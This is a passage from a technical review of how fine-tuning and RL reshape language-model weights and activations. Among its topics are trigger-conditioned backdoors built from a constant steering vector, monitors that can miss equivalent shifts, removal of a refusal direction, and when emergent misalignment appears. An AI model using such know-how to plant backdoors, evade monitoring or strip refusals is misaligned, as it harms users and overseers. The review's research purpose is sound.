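| DPO | 0.79 | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% |
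| Distillation on a stronger model's answers | 21.24 | 1.5% |

They conclude that the dominance of one direction is distinctive of RL. However, the accuracies follow the size of the update exactly. The 2.5% score also shows that the single direction damaged the model, since even the original weights would score far higher. The strongest SFT direction had to be amplified 13 times, in an update about a thousand times larger than the one from RL, and that alone could cause the damage.

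Scaling can't be the whole explanation, because SFT still reached only 47% when Cai and colleagues kept the strongest 90% of directions. That seems to conflict with Altaf's finding that deleting the weakest directions of a post-training update had no measurable effect on maths accuracy. The SFT run also used ten times the learning rate of the RL runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

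Early in RL, the single direction did slightly worse than the full update, but later it did equally well. Cai and colleagues suggest that early gradients are more dispersed and gradually settle on a common direction. They infer this from accuracy rather than from measuring the spectrum, though it would fit the falling effective rank in Liu and colleagues' RL runs. This pattern did not appear in every experiment. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to play a simple form of poker against itself, the model won 44% of games with the single direction and 43% with the full update at 40% of training. At the end of training, it won 62% with the single direction and 65% with the full update.

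### How much does a good linear fit prove?

Cai and colleagues also propose that the strongest direction changes in a nearly straight line during RL. They took that direction's output vector at each checkpoint and fitted a linear relation between the vector and the model's accuracy. On average, the fit accounted for 91.4% of the variation (R² = 0.914).

That is weak evidence, because the vector has thousands of entries and a run has far fewer checkpoints. The method, partial least squares, combines all the entries into one number, choosing the combination that best tracks accuracy. Even if the entries were pure noise, d entries measured at T checkpoints would give an R² of about d/(d + T), which is 0.995 for 4,096 entries and 20 checkpoints.

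Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, fit the path against the training step instead. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check each answer. They treat the whole update to a matrix as one long vector and look for the single direction that best describes its positions over time. They also call this "rank-1", but they mean something different from Cai and colleagues. If every entry of an update grew at a constant rate, its path would be rank-1 in this sense, even if the update were a full-rank matrix.

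For most matrices, the position along this direction followed a straight line with an R² above 0.98. In one representative matrix, the direction accounted for 81% of the variation captured by the five strongest directions. A pure random walk in a high-dimensional space would give similar figures, with an R² of about 0.96 and a share of about 84%. Each position in a random walk includes all the earlier steps, so later positions resemble one another even though the next step is unpredictable.

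Fitting a straight line to each weight separately is a better test. A single number that follows a random walk has an average R² of only about 0.44 against time, and this hardly depends on the length of the walk. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found median R² values between 0.73 and 0.87 in twelve RL runs, which covered several algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The weights in these runs evidently drifted steadily. The probabilities that the models gave to tokens in a fixed set of solutions also changed nearly linearly, with words such as "wait" and "but" steadily becoming more likely.

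The median for SFT was 0.43, about what a random walk would give. But that run used a learning rate of 10⁻³, 100 to 1,000 times the rates in the RL runs, and a different model and data set. Noise makes up more of the update at higher rates, so this result doesn't show that SFT lacks a steady drift at an ordinary learning rate.

### Forecasting the rest of an RL run

A more demanding test is to fit the path on early steps and use the fit to predict a later model. Wei and colleagues compared a straight line with a cubic curve, which necessarily fits the early steps at least as well. At step 500, the model predicted by the line had 71.6% accuracy on MATH, while the one predicted by the cubic had 0.1%.

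Cai and colleagues' forecasting method, AlphaRL, uses their fitted relation to find the direction that should correspond to a target accuracy. The table gives average scores on six reasoning tests for Qwen3-8B-Base trained with the RL algorithms DAPO, GRPO and RLOO.

| RL algorithm | 10% of training | Forecast from 10% | 40% of training | Forecast from 40% | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
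| DAPO | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The claimed speed-up of up to 2.5 times, with over 96% of performance kept, comes from forecasts made at 40% of training, when the checkpoints already had 87 to 91% of the final score. Forecasting closed 99% of the remaining gap for DAPO, 66% for GRPO and 47% for RLOO. Cai and colleagues also calibrated the method on test accuracy from MATH-500, one of the six tests, and set the target to the fully trained model's accuracy, which someone who wanted to stop a run early wouldn't know.

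Wei and colleagues need only the weights and the step numbers to fit their line. They trained three Qwen models on MATH for 500 steps, fitted the line to an early part of each run and extended it. These are the MATH accuracies when they fitted it to the first 75 steps.

| Model | Before training | Forecast for step 100 | Forecast for step 500 | Actual RL at step 500 | Forecast for step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
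| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 88.5% | 50.4% |

The forecasts for step 500 are good and depend little on the choice of window. With windows of 50 to 125 steps, the worst forecast was 3.8 points below the result of actual training. However, the forecasts for step 100, just beyond the window, already include 67% to 84% of the eventual gain, leaving only the slower later improvement to be predicted from the line.

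The forecasts became unreliable further ahead. More data did not always help. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a window of 125 steps gave only 50.9% at step 1,000. Wei and colleagues conclude that the best window must be found separately for each model. They also mention a rival method, NExt, whose developers argue that the path need not be linear and train a separate predictor.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar limit when they drew a line through the original model and the checkpoint at step 300. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose until they had extended the line to about step 900, then declined. They therefore alternated between real training and extrapolation. With 20 steps of RL followed by 100 extrapolated steps, the model exceeded 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 in ordinary training. To reach 40%, they needed 100 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, which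 made training only 1.6 times faster.

These straight-line forecasts can succeed even though the directions turn quickly in Liu and colleagues' RL runs, because the overlap score counts all 16 directions equally. If the strongest direction stayed fixed while the other fifteen turned completely, the score would fall to about 1/16, even though most of the energy might still lie in the same direction. The score is also measured against step 5, before an RL update has had much time to settle.

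### Why noisy rewards might straighten the path

Wang and colleagues attribute the steady drift to noise in the reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalises a sensible step in a failed solution along with the mistake. Over many batches, the mixed signals for rare patterns largely cancel, while the consistent signals for common patterns keep moving the weights in roughly the same direction.

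To test this, they added noise to SFT by reversing the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but fell when they added too much noise. Noise can therefore make a path straighter, but 0.58 is well below the R² of every RL run.

The rise may also occur because reversing some of the signs weakens the average update, so the model learns more slowly and stays longer in the early period when the gradient barely changes. Wang and colleagues argue that small updates are not the cause, because the average R² was still above 0.7 for weights that changed by more than 5% and for runs at ten times the usual learning rate. But their proof assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values.

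### Features that settle and features that keep changing

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training using features, directions in a model's activations that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions. For each of five checkpoints in each run, they trained a crosscoder, a small network that learns one set of features for reconstructing the activations of both the original model and the checkpoint.

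Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If the checkpoint's vector is much longer, the feature belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features most specific to each checkpoint and compared the lists. In SFT, many features from the first checkpoint's list stayed on the list throughout training. In RL, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no top features until near the end. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same pattern.

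The high overlap in SFT is fairly convincing, since noise would be unlikely to produce it. The low overlap in RL is harder to interpret. RL produced few strongly model-specific features, so many of its top 50 may have been nearly tied, and small errors could have reordered them. Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders can learn entirely different features, yet the comparison across checkpoints relies on five such crosscoders.

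The learning rates also differed by a factor of 50. By the SFT run's first checkpoint, its ηt was already about five times that of the entire RL run, even if each RL batch counts as two updates. SFT features may therefore settle early as measured by the amount of data seen, but not as measured by ηt.

### Which kind of run is easier to forecast?

On current evidence, the final weights of an RL run are easier to predict from its early stages than those of a supervised run. In maths training with GRPO, the first 15 to 20% of a run can be enough to construct a model about as accurate as the finished one. Both this prediction and the amplification of an early RL checkpoint rely on the weights drifting steadily during training.

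Extrapolation hasn't been tested as fairly on SFT as on RL. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report trying to extrapolate an SFT run, and both used much higher learning rates for SFT than for RL. Some supervised runs keep a steady direction, as Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers did for several epochs. The features that settle early also suggest that an SFT checkpoint could reveal much of what the model is learning, even if the run's exact final weights are hard to predict.

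The successful RL forecasts were for skills that improved gradually, mostly in maths. If a model starts exploiting a flaw in the reward at step 300, a line fitted to the first 75 steps can't predict the change.

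## How the change looks in the activations

A weight update that spreads over hundreds of directions can still shift a model's activations mostly in one direction. This is because the shift depends on both the update and the inputs to each matrix, and those inputs lie more along some directions than others.

### From the weight update to the activation shift

For one matrix with a fixed input x, the activation shift is Δh = ΔWx. In the toy model of signal and noise, the update at step 1,000 is a signal of strength 1 in a single direction plus independent noise in every entry. Suppose an input has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the signal's input direction. The signal shifts the output by 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The noise shifts each of the 1,000 output entries by about 0.003, for a total length of about 0.1. The squared lengths are 0.09 and 0.01, so the signal makes up 90% of the squared activation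 shift but only 9% of the weight energy.

The same calculation gives these shares at other steps.

| Step | Signal's share of the weight energy | Signal's share of the squared activation shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 47% |
| 25,000 | 0.4% | 26% |

This advantage comes entirely from the input's alignment with the signal. A random input in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the signal direction. For such an input, the signal would make up about 9% of the squared shift at step 1,000, the same as its share of the weight energy.

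Real inputs do line up with the update, because training builds the update from them. A single token's gradient is the product gxᵀ of the output sensitivity g and the input x, so one step of plain gradient descent on that token shifts the output for another input x′ by

Δh = −η g (x·x′)

The shift always lies along g, and it is larger the more x′ resembles the training input.

The strongest direction of a real update could therefore dominate the change in the activations, even though the update is only mildly concentrated. In Altaf's instruction updates, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy on average. If the other 895 directions of an 896 × 896 matrix shared the rest evenly, about 80% of the squared shift for an input with a cosine of 0.3 to the strongest direction would come from that direction.

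Averaging over prompts makes the signal even clearer. Suppose the shifts for many prompts each have a cosine of 0.3 with the signal direction and nothing else in common. Most of the noise cancels in the mean shift, and at step 1,000 the signal makes up 99% of the mean shift's squared length. The shifts for any two of these prompts have a cosine of about 0.91.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZO-Act*, tested how stable the favoured input directions are by fully fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three epochs on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The strongest input direction barely changed in all three layers they inspected. They also trained a version in which each matrix's update could respond only to that direction, and it reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for full fine-tuning. Allowing 32 directions lowered accuracy to 83.0%. This drop doesn't show that the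 other directions are useless, because their method estimates gradients from loss values alone, and those estimates get noisier with every added direction.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model has one matrix and no non-linear functions. In a real model, most of the weights sit in feed-forward blocks with gates, which scale each entry of a vector by an amount that depends on the input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out what a small weight change does to such a block. The block computes W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h), where φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To first order, fine-tuning changes its output by

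ΔW_d m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

where m is the vector that enters W_d. The first term behaves as in the toy model. In the other two, the gates reshape the shift differently for each input. For example, suppose ΔW_u h is (1, 1) for two prompts, but the gates are (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other. The shifts before W_d are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular even though the update has only one direction.

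Each block also adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a shift measured late in the model combines the contributions of many layers. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K K, 2026) isolates what an adapter itself adds, BAx, where x is the adapter's input. This equals the whole shift only where earlier layers have left x unchanged. Within a layer, measuring only the feed-forward output would miss much of what attention contributes. In a Llama model that Adila and colleagues examined, the feed-forward output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output.

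Different prompts can also line up with different parts of the update. If an update has ten signals and each prompt lines up with only one, the shift on each prompt is close to one-dimensional, but the shifts across all prompts together span ten dimensions.

### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

In the simplest case, fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to the activations for every input. Adding a chosen vector to the activations is called steering, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output.

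In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this simple case in several fine-tunes that had seemed more complicated. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts scattered across the fine-tuning data. In one task, the model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and is then tested on whether it can name the city. In another, it learns to pick the risky option in a series of choices and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risk-seeking.

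The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 adapter on one matrix in a single layer. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and each of the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, which means that on both texts the adapter was writing almost entirely along one of the 64 directions available to it.

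Even when the change lies along a single direction, its size and sign could still depend on the input. To test whether a constant vector was enough, the researchers extracted the average direction, fixed its length and added it to the original model. On a task about identifying a hidden mathematical function, this worked in the early layers, though less reliably than the adapter. They also trained a vector from scratch with all the original weights frozen. It did as well as the adapter or better on the risk, city and function tasks. In the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the codename, so it was constant for each codename but not across all text.

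Very different vectors can produce the same function. Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its codename. A monitor that compared the shift with one expected direction could therefore miss a change that has the expected effect.

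These results mostly come from adapters on a single layer. When the researchers put adapters on every layer, the model almost entirely failed the city and function tests, perhaps because it overfitted. A constant vector therefore describes well what one layer can learn, but it may not describe what the model learns in an ordinary run that trains all layers.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

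A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options after a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding a single constant vector at the last token of every prompt produced this behaviour with almost 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. This is surprising because the vector is the same whether or not the trigger is present.

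The explanation probably involves attention. At each token, the model computes a query and matches it against earlier tokens to determine which ones to take information from. The added vector may change the query so that it matches the trigger when the prompt contains it. Information from the trigger then pushes the model towards risk, but if the trigger is absent, the changed query has nothing to match. In a preliminary test, the researchers restored the original queries at the last token, and the backdoor stopped working once they did this in all the layers.

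The backdoor task did not demonstrate out-of-context reasoning, because neither the vector nor the adapter got the model to report that it had a backdoor. But it does show that a shift can be constant at one layer and depend on the prompt a few layers later, so finding a one-dimensional shift doesn't rule out conditional behaviour.

### Where one vector falls short

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues extended these tests to behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe habits it learned in fine-tuning. They trained models to take risks, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour.

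| Behaviour | Adapter on all layers | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | Main direction of the rank-1 shift | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game ("ring") | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game ("spring") | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

As expected, one direction captures most of the effect of a rank-1 adapter, since the adapter can push its matrix's output along only one line. A push of constant size works about as well as one that varies with the input, which is the more informative result. In the word game, the most complex task, the larger adapter still did better than any single vector.

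The vectors also did not represent general self-awareness. Those for risk and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and each had little effect on the other behaviour. A run that taught both habits would probably shift the activations along at least two dimensions.

The limit is clearer in mathematical reasoning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one constant vector for each layer, with the rest of the model frozen. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 29.3% before training, 79.9% with the vectors, 85.4% with a rank-4 LoRA and 86.5% with full fine-tuning. The vectors achieved 88% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the LoRA achieved 98%. In several other comparisons, the vectors also fell five to seven points short of full fine-tuning, and LoRA made up much or all of the difference.

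These figures probably make the vectors look somewhat better than they are. Only answers inside a required marker earned reward, and one base model started at 0.6%, so part of the gain must have come from learning the format. Full fine-tuning may also have performed below its potential. When trained on MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 44.5% on the MATH test with full fine-tuning but 51.4% with the vectors, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few training settings.

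Letting the shift depend on the input helps. Adila and colleagues trained small adapters that compute each shift from the activation itself. On average across their tasks and models, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training only 0.04% as many parameters. The shift that fine-tuning produces can apparently be simple even if it varies with the input.

### Features during supervised fine-tuning

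All these experiments were on finished adapters or vectors. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tracked activations during training. Chopra fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and, on the three larger ones, measured its activations after every 400 training examples. Chopra also passed the activations through sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. The SAEs had learned their features from the original model, and Chopra kept them fixed.

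These are the average cosines between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 of 26, for training on MultiNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training examples | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that stable-looking activations hide a large change in the features, but the activations are less stable than a raw cosine of 0.96 makes them look. The part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the whole vector. The feature cosine can also exaggerate small movements, because a feature stays at exactly zero until the activation crosses a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch it on or off. Without a random shift of the same size for comparison, it is hard to say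 how much of the drop in feature cosine reflects meaningful change.

Much of the change came early. The first 400 examples, a fifth of the run, account for 73% of the total fall in the raw cosine on MultiNLI and 59% of the fall in the feature cosine. On GSM8K the figures are 78% and 71%, and on a set of harmful requests both are about 80%. On MultiNLI, though, the features kept changing at a fair pace after the raw activations had nearly settled.

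Chopra also subtracted the mean from the shifts at the end of training and split the remainder into singular directions. The strongest direction held 68 to 89% of the variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33% at layer 22. These shares correspond to stable ranks of 1.1 to 1.5 at layer 7 and 3.1 to 5.8 at layer 22. By comparison, Altaf's instruction updates had stable ranks averaging about 29 in the query matrices of a somewhat smaller model. Full fine-tuning can therefore produce low-dimensional shifts, even after any constant vector is removed.

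The shift became more diffuse in deeper layers, as expected if gates and later layers turn a simple change into many different ones. Chopra measured this only at the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether the shift also spreads during training. The strong direction at layer 7 might come from a few unusual tokens. Chopra sampled from all positions, whereas Wang, Engels and colleagues left out the earliest tokens because the shifts there sometimes became very large.

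Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, but the support for this is weaker. It rests on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Because the method lists the ten most disrupted features for each unusual direction it finds, these counts only show that it found three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By raw cosine, safety training changed layer 7 less than training on MultiNLI or GSM8K did.

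### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond to new inputs rather than creating new ones. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs left only 2 to 3% more variance unexplained in the chat models than in the base models.

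They then selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17% of all tokens. The SAE could use 100 features per token, and the overlap scores imply that the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. So the old SAE still worked, but the chat model used a different set of its features.

Refusal gives the most concrete example. Earlier work had found a single direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction by combining 64 base-model features, chosen because they responded most to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they instead chose the 64 features by their response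 in the base model, about 70% of answers remained safe. The two sets had only five features in common.

This is good evidence that refusal uses features that already existed. It doesn't rule out new ones, because the approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about three-quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. The base model also saw the requests in a different format, which may account for some of the difference between the two lists. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show when during training the features came to be used for refusal.

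*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths mainly shifted a small subset of the model's features. But an SAE trained on the original model doesn't always fit the fine-tuned one. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), standard fine-tuning of an image model erased about 80% of the original features. The SAE's reconstructions also became worse than guessing the average activation, so the 80% may partly reflect the SAE's poor fit.

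That problem affects any study that uses a fixed SAE to follow a training run. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found that fixed SAEs became steadily less reliable as models trained on their own output, most of all in later layers. Chopra's feature cosines also fell furthest in the latest layer measured. Training the SAEs further mostly restored their reconstructions, but in the Pythia models, information about a task remained spread over more features than before. A low reconstruction error late in a run therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature still matches its label.

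### An early burst of reorganisation

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, measured a third aspect of the change, how prompts are arranged relative to one another. They used rank-8 adapters to fine-tune four models with one to seven billion parameters on helpful replies, harmless replies or a mixture of the two. They saved a checkpoint every five steps for about the first 50 steps. At each checkpoint, they ran 250 prompts of a given kind and treated each prompt's last-token activation as a point in space.

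Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud. It links every pair of points closer than some distance ε, then increases ε. As ε grows, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A barcode records the values of ε at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. The distance between the barcodes of two successive checkpoints shows how fast the cloud is changing shape.

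In all four models, this speed rose, peaked and then fell. It peaked at steps 15 to 20 in Gemma-3-1B and at steps 5 to 10 in the two largest models. Repeated runs with different seeds gave nearly the same curves in the three models checked. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints removed the early concentration of change in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

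The rise may come more from LoRA than from the data. An adapter's effective learning rate grows during a run, so movement should speed up at first. Full fine-tuning might show the fall without the rise.

It is unclear whether the reorganisation came before the change in behaviour. Malhotra and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' next-token probabilities were changing. That speed peaked one checkpoint after the barcode speed in five of nine runs, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so a one-checkpoint lead is the smallest the study could detect.

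### When the different measures settle

The average activation and the total variance of the cloud also changed fastest in the early burst. In Gemma's run on harmless replies, both had almost settled by about step 35, while the barcodes were still changing. Chopra's features also kept changing after the raw activations had almost settled, though that was a different kind of run over a much longer timescale.

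The features can change completely while the average shift and total variance stay the same. This would happen if fine-tuning first moved half the prompts by +1 along feature A and the other half by −1, and later training replaced A with an unrelated feature B. Averaging also hides most of any independent movement. If 250 prompts each move a distance d in unrelated directions, their average moves only d/√250, or about 6% of d. Some of the late change in the barcodes could therefore be noise that averages out. A random point cloud of the same size had about 238 loops, so most individual loops probably mean little.

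Activations can also lose information long after their average has stopped moving. In the grammar experiment, for example, the representations of deleted rules decayed slowly under noise. A flat mean-shift curve is therefore weak evidence that a run has finished changing the model.

In the three models with repeated runs, Malhotra and colleagues could not tell the helpful, harmless and mixed runs apart by their barcodes during the early burst. Differences emerged later, mostly in the size of the change. The first checkpoints may still contain information about what a run is teaching, because a barcode depends only on the distances between points. Adding the same vector to every prompt's activations leaves those distances unchanged, so the barcodes would miss a constant steering vector of any size. The average shifts of the three runs could therefore have pointed in different directions even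 during the burst.

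## When new behaviour appears during a run

In the runs that Malhotra and colleagues followed, the activations reorganised fastest within the first 20 steps. An early internal change like this can serve as a warning only if the new behaviour appears later. Most of the evidence on timing comes from studies of emergent misalignment, which differ on how late and how suddenly it appears.

### A sharp turn in a rank-1 adapter

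In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that makes a model broadly misaligned. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Models with 14 billion parameters could give 40% misaligned answers while staying 99% coherent.

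A rank-1 adapter has a single output direction, which researchers can follow through training. Let v(t) be the adapter's output vector at step t. Turner and colleagues measured how sharply its path bends:

c(t) = cosine between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

On a straight path, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. At a right-angle turn, c is 0, and c is +1 if the vector reverses direction.

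The path of the adapter's weights bent sharply within a narrow window of steps. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the transition appeared both in the weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling the adapter. A model may give misaligned answers when its adapter is scaled up while its ordinary answers are still mostly harmless, so the two transitions coinciding doesn't show when a user would first notice a change. The paper also makes a theoretical prediction that behaviour changes after gradient size peaks.

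The path can also bend, and c rise, because the steady part of each step has faded, without the adapter learning a new direction. If each step has a steady part and a random part of equal length, c is about −0.83. If the random part is five times as long, c is about −0.17. If successive steps are independent noise, the earlier and later movements are nearly perpendicular and c is about 0, just as at a right-angle turn. Turner and colleagues also saw a peak in the size of the gradient, which makes a real turn more likely.

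### A replication that half worked

*An Emergent Mirage* repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with the same scaling factor and learning rate. The data were 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training ran in three phases of about 700 steps, for example on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again.

In the first phase, c spiked at about step 200, but misaligned answers had already become common soon after the risky training began. In later phases, when the behaviour changed again, c rose and fell in waves without another such spike, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

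This is evidence against using the turn as a marker of misalignment, though the comparison is loose. The spike comes from a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates from a rank-32 adapter, and the researchers tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint. The rank-32 run also had a gradient spike near step 200, which the researchers call spurious. Arguably, the paper replicated the internal part of Turner and colleagues' result but not the behavioural part.

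The same experiments cast doubt on how easily misalignment can be reversed. At first, five steps on 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and further risky training no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again.

There is better evidence that realignment happens at all. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Training on secure code cut its misalignment to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The length problem therefore casts more doubt on how quickly realignment happens and how long it lasts than on whether it happens.

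### Learning the task first

Schreiber and Goldstein looked at whether misalignment appears before or after the model has learned its narrow task. They compared checkpoints trained on insecure code with their secure-code counterparts, and defined the last safe checkpoint as the latest one with no statistically significant difference in alignment. The table covers the seven runs on open models that became misaligned, ordered from earliest to latest. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each appear twice because they became misaligned with both random seeds.

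| Last safe step (of 40) | Share of task learned | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 8 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B |
| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B |
| 32 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

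Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment emerges late, but this means late relative to learning the task, which can still be early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 was no longer safe after step 8, a fifth of the way through its run. If checkpoints were several steps apart, a monitor would have had only one or two chances to raise an alarm by then.

The definition of "safe" is also lenient, because a checkpoint can pass when its measurements are noisy. At the end of training, one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run scored 1.34 points worse than its control on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not significant. A smaller difference of 1.02 points was significant for Qwen3-235B. The researchers also searched backwards from the end of each run, so a single checkpoint that passed by chance late in training would make misalignment seem to start later than it did.

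Under adversarial prompts, unlike in the ordinary test, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its secure-code control. Some of the change in Qwen3-235B was probably in place before the ordinary test detected it, and an internal monitor would help in such cases.

Models don't always learn the task before the new behaviour appears. Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and scores fell significantly in 13 of the insecure-code runs. In 11 of these, the model had learned over 90% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In the other two, Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 6%. With a different random seed, both models learned the task first.

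Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the task on average, and no run kept 90% of the task performance without becoming misaligned.

Early stopping prevents unwanted behaviour only if the model isn't trained further. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with continued training.

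In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment emerged more gradually, increasing steadily and roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss.

Both accounts could be true. A score for writing insecure code stops rising once the model writes it reliably, but the loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident. Misalignment could therefore track the loss throughout training and still seem to start after the model has learned the task.

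### How a threshold makes gradual change look sudden

A similar problem affects the measurement of misalignment itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities can seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which a test reports only whether a hidden score Z exceeds a threshold τ. The result can then jump from 0 to 1 while Z changes smoothly.

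Studies of emergent misalignment usually have another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and count coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily during training. The table shows the results a test with 400 answers would give.

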